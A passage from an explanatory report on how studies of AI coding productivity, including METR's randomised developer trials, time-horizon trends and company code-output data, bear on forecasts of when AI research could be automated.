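# What evidence on AI coding productivity implies for forecasts of automated AI research

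## Why forecasts of automated AI research start from coding: the case in spring 2025

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of the people who develop AI: writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. The leading companies are openly aiming for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Forecasters disagree about when AI research will be automated and how much faster AI would then improve. Most start from programming, because it is the part of the job that AI does best and the easiest to measure. They therefore use studies of how quickly programmers finish their work as evidence about the future of AI as a whole.

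METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be. Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on computing power, benchmark scores and other trends in AI, and builds models of where those trends lead. The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses humans by the end of the year.

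### The feedback argument

The argument for starting from coding is that AI tools let people write code faster, which speeds up research because researchers test most of their ideas by writing and running code. Faster research yields better AI models sooner. Those models speed up coding further and begin to help with other parts of research, and the cycle repeats.

Those steps don't guarantee that progress will accelerate. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the loop may speed up AI progress only temporarily. If AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, progress keeps accelerating, which is called an intelligence explosion. Forethought, a research organisation, argued in spring 2025 that once AI could do all of AI research, better software alone could plausibly produce an intelligence explosion without any more hardware.

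The main reason for doubt is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said this kind of rapid acceleration is the threat that concerns METR most. But he also thought compute and data might still limit research even if AI multiplied the supply of talent by several orders of magnitude.

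### Coding uplift, labour uplift and the pace of progress

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "speedup" to mean different things. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programming work. An uplift of 2x means the same work takes half the time, and anything below 1x is a slowdown. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up all of a researcher's work, including coding. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve overall, measured as a multiple of an earlier rate.

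Take a researcher who codes for half of a forty-hour week, and suppose AI doubles her coding speed. Her twenty hours of coding shrink to ten, the other twenty stay as they were, and she finishes the week's work in thirty hours. Her labour uplift is 40/30, or 1.33x. In general, if f is the share of time spent coding and s is the coding uplift:

labour uplift = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It gives the following values:

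| Share of time spent coding (f) | Coding 2x faster | Coding 10x faster | Infinitely fast coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18x | 1.37x | 1.43x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.82x | 2x |
| 80% | 1.67x | 3.57x | 5x |

If f is one half, even infinitely fast coding only doubles output. One half is a common guess. METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses it because it is roughly the median of the values that people he asks find reasonable, but he says he is quite unsure of it.

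The formula's weakness is that it assumes a fixed mix of work. When coding gets faster, researchers may do more of it in place of other work, for instance by building three versions of an experiment instead of debating which one to build. Kwa's general version has a parameter for how well code can substitute for other work. When the parameter is zero, this version reduces to the formula above. When it is one, a common assumption in economics, labour uplift is s to the power f. It can then grow without limit, and tenfold coding speed gives 3.2x rather than 1.8x.

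The pace of progress rises by less than labour uplift, because experiments need compute as well as people. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress scales with labour uplift to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. Combined with the conversion from coding speed to labour uplift, this rule implies that a company whose programmers work ten times faster, with no extra compute, would progress between 1.4 and 1.9 times as fast.

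### METR's time horizons

To predict when AI might do the coding by itself, forecasters needed a trend to extend, and METR published one in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured models by the length of the tasks they could finish, where length means the time a skilled person takes. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of several files probably contains a password. Others take a working day or more, such as making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

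METR timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted most of the tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as the logistic function of β(log h − log t), where β sets the steepness. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half.

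The best model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only about 15 minutes at 80%. Across models released since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days). For models from 2024 onwards, the doubling time appeared closer to four months, though this estimate relied on very few data points. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 on METR's updated tasks.

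METR extended the trend line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, which is about how long a new employee takes to start being useful. Going from one hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings. Counting from March 2025, AI would reach that horizon in mid-2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or around September 2027 if it takes four. METR's central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. This is slightly later than the mid-2029 figure because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the long-run trend line.

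Even if AI reached a month-long time horizon, the effect on AI research would remain uncertain. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) considered a future in which AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects. The median probability they gave to a threefold acceleration in that future was only 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters.

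Nathan Witkin also raises a serious objection to the line itself in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the human times are badly inflated. METR recruited its professionals largely through its own network, paid them by the hour, and gave them tasks in code they had never seen. When METR's contractors fixed real issues in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so a task rated at five hours might take one hour for the person who would normally do it.

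METR replies that a constant error hardly affects the forecast. If every time is ten times too long, the true horizon in 2025 was six minutes, and reaching a month takes 3.3 more doublings, which adds less than two years. Witkin answers that the error is probably not constant. Experts could not do very short tasks much faster, but they might do long ones much faster, in which case the true trend is flatter.

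He may well be right, but the effect on the forecast can be roughly estimated. Suppose GPT-2, the 2019 model at the start of the series, had a horizon of two seconds. (One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says it makes no real difference whether the figure is half a second or three.) Going from two seconds to one hour in six years takes about eleven doublings. If the horizon at the end was really six minutes instead of an hour, and the two seconds is correct, it takes seven and a half. The trend is still exponential, but the doubling time rises to nearly ten months and the month-long horizon moves from 2029 to about 2033.

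The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as unclear feedback or real-time coordination. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as quickly on them as on the cleaner ones. So the trend is decent evidence about well-specified coding but weak evidence about research judgement.

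### The superhuman coder in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project still based its forecast on METR's trend, writing in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start." But the forecast's first milestone covered only coding.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, defined a superhuman coder as an AI agent that finishes the coding tasks of AI research, in any researcher's area of expertise, an average of 30 times faster than a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its compute budget. The coding tasks include implementing experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first.

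In the scenario this AI arrives in March 2027. The forecasters' own medians, once they had allowed for everything outside their models, were later:

| Forecaster | Extending time horizons | Benchmarks and gaps | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland (AI Futures Project) | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Nikola Jurkovic (then a part-time METR intern) | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch (professional forecasters) | none | 2032 | 2033 |

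Lifland's overall 80% interval was wide, running from 2026 to beyond 2050. The case for 2027 was that it was among the most likely single years in every model. In May 2025, after outside criticism, Lifland revised both of his models, which moved their medians to 2029 and 2030.

The time-horizon method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and assumes that it doubles about every 4.5 months until it reaches a target. Lifland's median target was ten working years on tasks like METR's, with a range from one month to 1,200 years; Jurkovic's median was six weeks. Lifland's figure implies about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they take six years, until 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take three years. Lifland gave such acceleration a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, and the model added a further speedup from AI helping with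 research along the way. A 2027 median depends heavily on these two assumptions.

The other method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research engineering problems, and a projection that AI would match the best humans on it in about 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed the gaps between the benchmark and real work at an AI company, and estimated how long each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland's median estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, three for large codebases, six for working without ready-made tests, and about seven for becoming cheap and fast enough. With smaller gaps included, his medians add up to about 42 months. Lifland put more weight on this method because it accounts for the gaps explicitly, though most of the estimates are based on intuition.

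Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expected coding to be automated before research judgement because code is plentiful as training data and easy to check, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. The choice of experiment is much harder to score. They expected human scientists to direct large teams of AI coders until an AI could do the whole job of the best human researcher. They thought going from AI coders to such an AI would most likely take about four years if humans alone did the work, and about four months with AI's help.

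That compression depends on how much a superhuman coder speeds up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it would make coding about 100 times faster and forecast that algorithmic progress would go 5 times faster. Under the time-share formula, a 5x gain requires researchers to spend at least 80% of their time coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that companies would reorganise their research once code took little time to write. A company could put all its compute behind its most promising team, because that team would no longer leave the chips idle while it wrote the next program (a gain of 1.5x to 3x). It could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruined a run, and test more variables at once. They multiplied their guesses for these gains, marked the result down a little because identical AIs share blind spots, and got 5.8x. They also assumed that algorithms account for only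 about half of AI progress and growing compute for the rest, so 5x faster algorithmic progress means roughly 3x faster progress overall.

Smaller speedups mattered too, since any help from AI before the milestone brings it closer, so the forecast also needed figures for tools already in use. Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants were making algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Both authors expected a speedup of 5% to 60% by the time AI had mastered RE-Bench, reasoning that compute bottlenecks might reduce a 50% gain in productivity to a 15% gain in algorithmic progress. These estimates were judgements, made a few months before METR's randomised trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI.

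A bug in the simulation made the speedups grow too quickly. Halfway through the rise from a multiplier of 1.1 to one of 8.5, the code gave 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The authors later estimated that this had shifted the median by about nine months. Their replacement model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model had, in significant part because they expected less help from AI before that point.

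## The 2025 finding that AI slowed experienced developers, and what people concluded from it

The forecasts of spring 2025 relied on guesses about how much AI was already helping programmers. METR was measuring this during the same months, in part because high benchmark scores don't show that working programmers get more done. Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained, need little background knowledge and are scored automatically. METR also wanted early warning if AI began to speed up AI research, and its *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer treats tracking such acceleration as a top priority.

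Earlier studies had found that AI helps programmers, but their results were hard to apply to real work. In one, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI, though the models had probably seen many similar servers in training. Others followed programmers at their normal jobs and counted lines of code or batches of submitted changes. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, since AI tends to write longer code and developers can split one task into several batches.

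### The trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports METR's randomised trial with 16 open-source developers. They had worked on their own projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting up the work afterwards.

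Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. They could use any AI tool they liked, or none, on 136 of those tasks. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

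Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
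| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

The 19% slowdown comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard the developers expected each task to be. A plain comparison of average times gives 34%, because the AI group was assigned slightly harder tasks by chance. Other ways of measuring and estimating the effect also showed a slowdown. Still, the confidence interval only just excludes zero, so the direction of the effect is much less certain than the headline suggests.

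### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine. They call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups properly.

Most of the evidence concerns how well these developers knew their code. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves as experts and on tasks they could do from memory. AI seemed to help more with unfamiliar work. One developer who was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time thought AI had saved him three hours. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking lines of code had to stay because older software depended on them. They made more mistakes in large, complicated projects.

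Those mistakes took time to deal with. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code. In the screen recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took another 4%.

The remaining explanation is that the developers were too optimistic about the AI's usefulness. They were free to ignore it, so anyone who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped. They kept using it because they thought it was helping, though some may also have preferred it because it made the work less tiring.

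A common objection to the result is that the developers lacked experience with the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before. The data give this objection little support, because developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. However, The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that one participant, Quentin Anthony, took 38% less time with AI. He blamed the general slowdown on developers treating AI as a "magic bullet". He may be right, but the average developer did only about 15 tasks, so some of his speedup could be luck.

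Another participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they lost much of the gain from AI to social media, because they browsed while a prompt ran and kept browsing long after it finished. They did this less during the trial, when they were being more conscientious. But the recordings show somewhat more idle time when developers could use AI. Better habits and a bell when the model finishes would eliminate some of this idle time, even if the models didn't improve.

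### The perception gap

The perception gap is the difference between the speedup people believe AI gives them and the measured speedup. The developers thought AI cut their time by 20%, which would mean working at 1/0.80, or 1.25x, their normal speed. They actually took 19% longer, which means they worked at 1/1.19, or 0.84x, their normal speed. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.25/0.84, or about 1.5.

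The finding that developers overstated their speed is more secure than the slowdown. If the true effect was at the favourable end of the confidence interval, with tasks taking 2% longer, developers still overstated their speed by a factor of 1.28. At the other end, the factor was 1.74. METR (2025) considered leading with this finding for that reason, and because it seemed more likely than the exact slowdown to hold in other settings. But staff put the slowdown in the title of the main chart. They were confident that it was real for these developers, and they thought it deserved clear reporting partly because it was in tension with METR's own work on time horizons.

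The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times the tasks actually took. They therefore had a fair idea of which tasks were long and which were short, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

This finding made METR more pessimistic about tracking the acceleration of AI research by surveying AI companies' staff. A survey is much cheaper than a trial, and companies are more likely to agree to one. But if experienced developers can mistake a slowdown for a speedup even after tens of hours of using AI, a survey in which staff report a 1.25x speedup doesn't show that there is any speedup.

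A single trial can't establish that dividing the answers by 1.5 is the right way to correct such surveys, because two other rules fit the trial equally well. Suppose staff at an AI company say they work twice as fast with AI. Dividing by 1.5 gives 1.3x. But the developers in the trial also overestimated their speedup by 0.41, and subtracting 0.41 from 2 gives 1.6x. The error can also be measured in time. The developers thought they needed 80% of their usual time and really needed 119%, a difference of 39 points. Adding 39 points to the 50% that the company's staff believe they need gives 89%, which is a speedup of only 1.1x.

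The error may also shrink as AI gets more useful, since someone who finishes a week's work in an afternoon is unlikely to be wrong about whether AI sped them up. Staff who report a large gain may be counting projects they would never have started without AI. The trial deliberately excluded such projects by fixing the list of tasks in advance.

### The argument against near-term automation

The feedback loop in AI 2027 begins with AI making programmers faster, but critics of short timelines could now point to a controlled trial in which AI made experienced programmers slower. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, the time-share formula converts the trial's coding uplift of 0.84x into a labour uplift of 0.91x, and the developers' own estimate of 1.25x into 1.11x. If the trial's result held inside AI companies, AI was slowing their research by about 9% while their staff believed it was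 speeding it up by about 11%. Jurkovic would then have been wrong to guess that AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress.

People also questioned the evidence for short timelines. In online debates about forecasting, they asked how the steeply rising time horizons METR reported could be consistent with its finding that AI tools slowed developers down. One answer was that the benchmarks measured something too narrow to support forecasts about research. The finding also made users' enthusiasm weaker evidence that the tools helped. Newman, who had reviewed METR's paper before publication, stressed in *Not So Fast* (2025) that even experienced developers "dramatically overestimate" their gains.

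Becker and colleagues concluded more narrowly that the slowdown was some evidence that AI is less capable in real work than on benchmarks. They said it didn't show that AI slows most programmers, or that later models wouldn't speed up the same developers on the same projects. They thought their results were compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

It is hard to say whether work at AI companies resembles the work in the trial. Engineers who maintain a company's main training software know a large, demanding codebase very well, as the trial's developers did. A researcher who writes a short, throwaway program for one experiment is in a very different position, with less reason to care about documentation or style. How much AI speeds up a company's coding overall depends on the mix of these two kinds of work, which the trial didn't measure.

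Even a perfect measurement inside an AI company would have been weak evidence about when automation would arrive, because a forecast depends on how fast uplift is rising and one trial measures only its level. A rise from 0.6x a year earlier to 0.84x would have been a sign of rapid improvement, while no change over that year would have given the sceptics a much better case. The trial was good evidence against the claim that AI was already speeding up this kind of work, but weak evidence about what would happen by 2027 or 2030.

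### Passing tests and passing review

In its *Research Update* (August 2025), METR tried to explain the clash with its time-horizon results. It gave an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial, with no human help. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR scored the agent's work with tests written by those developers, which the agent couldn't see, then read 15 of its attempts to judge whether the project could accept the code as it stood.

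The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. That is close to what you'd expect from its time horizon of about an hour, so the tests weren't unusually hard for AI to pass. But none of the 15 attempts was good enough to accept. Even the four that passed all the developers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of those four had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems.

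METR's time horizons are mostly based on tasks that are scored automatically. Developers in the trial had to get their code past a human reviewer, who also cares whether other people can read and maintain it. An AI can therefore have a one-hour time horizon and still leave much of the work on a one-hour task unfinished. METR estimated that the AI attempts that passed the tests would each need another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task.

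This explains part of the slowdown, but the estimates don't imply one. Across all 15 attempts, including the failures, the average repair time was 42 minutes. A developer who started from the agent's code and spent 42 minutes fixing it would finish well before one who spent 1.3 hours writing everything from scratch. Developers could have spent the missing time prompting, waiting, and reading unfamiliar code to find its faults. The researchers, who describe their estimates as very rough, also made them by comparing the agent's code with a finished human solution, which a developer in the middle of a task doesn't have.

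Forecasts depend on whether the gap between passing tests and passing review closes. METR saw the agents make partial progress on documentation and code quality, and thought these skills might be improving about as fast as core programming while remaining behind it. In that case the gap delays automation by a fixed number of doublings, as a constant error in the human completion times would. If companies can train models well only on work that a computer can score, the gap could widen instead. METR suggested that AI judges might provide a training signal for other work, but left open how well that would work. It also noted that these two projects have unusually high standards and that a better-equipped agent might have done better.

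### How forecasters moved by the end of 2025

Several prominent forecasters moved their dates later in the second half of 2025, but they mostly gave reasons other than the trial. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He doesn't mention the trial, although he knew about it (Becker and colleagues thank him for feedback on their work).

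He based this on time horizons, which had doubled about every 135 days in 2025. That was faster than the long-run trend, but he had thought a much bigger jump was plausible. He now expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. At that rate, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in four years. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require doublings every 96 days, which he thought was about 25% likely. He also expected a substantial delay between that point and the automation of research engineering, and a further delay before AI could do all of AI research.

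The AI 2027 authors gave more dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their medians for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Eli Lifland | Daniel Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | no new figure |
| August 2025 | no new figure | end of 2029 |
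| November 2025 | 2035 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | start of 2035 | December 2030 |

Lifland attributes his two-year change in July to corrections to the timelines model "and downlift". "Downlift" almost certainly refers to METR's trial, which had come out that month. This is the clearest case of a forecaster moving a date because of the trial, but he doesn't say how much of the change it accounts for. His corrections in May had already moved his models' medians by about as much, so the trial's share may have been small. He attributes a further two-year change in November to early results from the new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo's August figure came after a conversation with Greenblatt, whose update he broadly agreed with, and in November he said progress was somewhat slower than in AI 2027.

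The new model, published in December 2025, changed the headline milestone from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder. This is an AI that could do all of a company's coding by itself, using 5% of the company's compute, as productively as the company's human coders working without AI. In a later version, AI Futures Project defines it as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Automated Coder's efficiency requirement is weaker than the superhuman coder's.

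The model still extends METR's time-horizon trend to a target and adjusts it for AI's help with research, but less crudely than before. Once AI has automated coding, the model tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Lifland's own median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, after he adjusted for what the model leaves out.

To compare the models directly, AI Futures Project ran both with Lifland's median settings and looked at the old milestone, the superhuman coder. Its predicted arrival moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from expecting less help from AI before full coding automation. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and including experiment compute added another. Revised settings added the last year, including 0.6 years because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the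 group expected.

The forecasters attribute the two-year item to the bug in the old simulation, a more pessimistic curve for AI's help between the present and the milestone, and their earlier failure to account for improvements getting harder to find, although it is what one might expect if the trial had influenced them. They also say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. A footnote cites the trial as a counterweight to a survey in which Anthropic researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity. The forecasters concluded that AI's effect on research was unclear but probably not zero.

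Kokotajlo wanted more measurements like METR's. He thought coding uplift would be a much better trend to extend than time horizons if there were a high-quality study every six months. Forecasters could then estimate when AI would make every engineer ten times faster, instead of guessing which time horizon corresponds to full automation. METR had started a second experiment in August 2025 but judged its results unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to work without AI (METR, 2026).

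## How coding speedups became an input to forecasts, January to September 2026

METR's second experiment was unreliable, but its results suggested a speedup. METR (2026) recruited 57 open-source developers, including ten from the first trial. The developers recorded more than 800 tasks on 143 projects, and METR again randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. By then, many developers had switched to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run code on their own.

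| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more | 0.84x |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| Second experiment, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

Both new intervals include zero. The swing among returning developers is suggestive because they also took part in the first trial, but there are only ten of them, and their interval overlaps with the first trial's.

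METR's main concern was missing data. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users did not take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

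The missing tasks are the ones AI helps with most, so the measured speedup is probably too low. Suppose a developer has ten hours of work and keeps three hours of it out of the experiment, and AI would make those three hours of work five times faster. If AI takes 4% off the other seven hours, the measured uplift is 1.04x. Across all ten hours, AI would cut the time to 7.3 hours, an uplift of 1.37x. METR thought only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who are probably the most like staff at AI companies.

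METR also tried a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Compared with the time the staff actually spent, the estimates implied time savings of about 1.5x to 13x. This method has the opposite problem from the experiment because it covers only tasks that people chose to give to an AI, so uplift across all of their coding was probably lower.

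### What workers said about their own productivity

Surveys take even less effort, and METR ran one between February and April 2026, although it had found a gap between perceived and actual speedups the year before. It asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, separately about how AI changed their speed and the value of their work. Someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard ten times faster than by hand, but gain little if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

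The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed. The median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. On one of these questions, respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

These answers may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the first trial. Seven respondents answered at least 10x to two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The 1.3x for March 2025 is also close to the speedup the first trial's developers believed they were getting at about that time, when AI was actually slowing them down.

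Staff at Anthropic reported larger gains. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its new model Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff had estimated how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI, and the geometric mean was about 4x. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the poll covered 130 people from its research teams, with a median also around 4x. The question concerned projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work they did only because AI made it easy. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents might not have thought hard about the question.

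METR had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR thought the survey gave little evidence either way, because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

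In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt interprets the 4x figure strictly, as a labour uplift of 4x. If he believed it, he would cut his median time to the Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3, mostly because it would mean AI was already much closer to the milestone than he had thought.

He considered a true 4x very unlikely. His rough guess was a labour uplift of 1.55x, with 1.75x for research engineering alone, and he believed that the better-informed people at Anthropic would give a number closer to 1.5x than 4x. The estimates differ partly because "four times as productive" can mean several things. If an engineer would need four weeks to repeat last week's work without AI, that doesn't mean AI made her four times as useful, because without AI she would have chosen different work.

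Anthropic's other statements are hard to reconcile with a labour uplift of 4x. The company estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt thought a labour uplift of about 5x would be enough, and that the AI Futures Model implies about 8x. Either Anthropic is much more pessimistic about how labour turns into progress, or its survey measured something looser than labour uplift.

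Readers raised further doubts in replies to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. One argued that people who have just received a new model first notice the tasks it speeds up, and only later the tasks that now hold them back. Another quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in February estimated the total speedup from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. His estimate predates Mythos, but it is far below 4x.

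### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also had output data, which don't depend on engineers' impressions of their own speed. It reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of finished code into the shared codebase per person per day as they had before 2025. By May, Claude had written over 80% of the code being merged. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

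Kwa calculated the labour uplift that an eightfold rise in code would imply. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If they still spend half their time coding, they must produce eight times as much code per hour of coding. Raising that coding uplift to the power of ½, coding's share of their time, gives a labour uplift of √8, or 2.83x.

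But faster coding might change how researchers divide their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they will soon have enough of it and code for fewer hours, so each hour must produce more than eight times as much to explain the total. If code is a good substitute, they will code for longer, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. Kwa represents this with σ, the elasticity of substitution. Write g for coding uplift, U for labour uplift and M for the rise in code output. With half the original time spent coding, his equations are:

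U = [½g^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

When M is 8, they give the following values, with σ = 1 as a limiting case:

| σ | Coding uplift (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

Coding uplift varies almost fivefold in this table, but labour uplift hardly changes. This is partly a coincidence, because the effects cancel best when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4. Under the time-share formula, where σ is zero, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that this formula's estimates are too low, provided that researchers are writing code because it is useful.

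That proviso is where the derivation is weakest. Kwa considers several ways in which the new code could be worth less than the old:

- AI may help most with code that matters least. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x.
- AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing the 8x by a middle value of 1.83, and again allowing for less important code, gives a labour uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x.
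- Researchers may write code they barely need. Kwa's colleagues build things like a diagram of all the dependencies between tasks in a project, which nobody would have made by hand.

Kwa's central estimate is still about 2.5x, and it would be higher if AI also helps with work other than coding. Others at METR disagree. One thinks AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be nearly worthless, which would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and a labour uplift of only 1.6x. Some of the code may also be for products rather than research. Anthropic could settle much of this by having people or AI models judge samples of its old and new code, which outsiders can't do.

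Epoch AI found a similar rise in output at OpenAI. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each batch of merged changes. It then added up the estimated hours for each person's working day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of those days contained more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The earlier figure comes from only two days out of 101, but larger samples from the second half of 2025 gave about 1%.

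Epoch calls its estimate an upper bound on the time saved. Without AI, engineers wouldn't spend 30 hours reproducing what they now make in a day. They would build something smaller or build it differently, so the value of AI to them is less than 30 hours. The AI judges also disagreed, with the highest estimate for a typical batch 2.5 times the lowest. If the judges' errors are consistent, they affect the level of the estimate more than its trend, which resembles Anthropic's. Anthropic's code output was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. The large increases in engineers' output at two companies in early 2026 are decent evidence that uplift was rising, but weaker evidence of how high it was.

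### Turning uplift into a date

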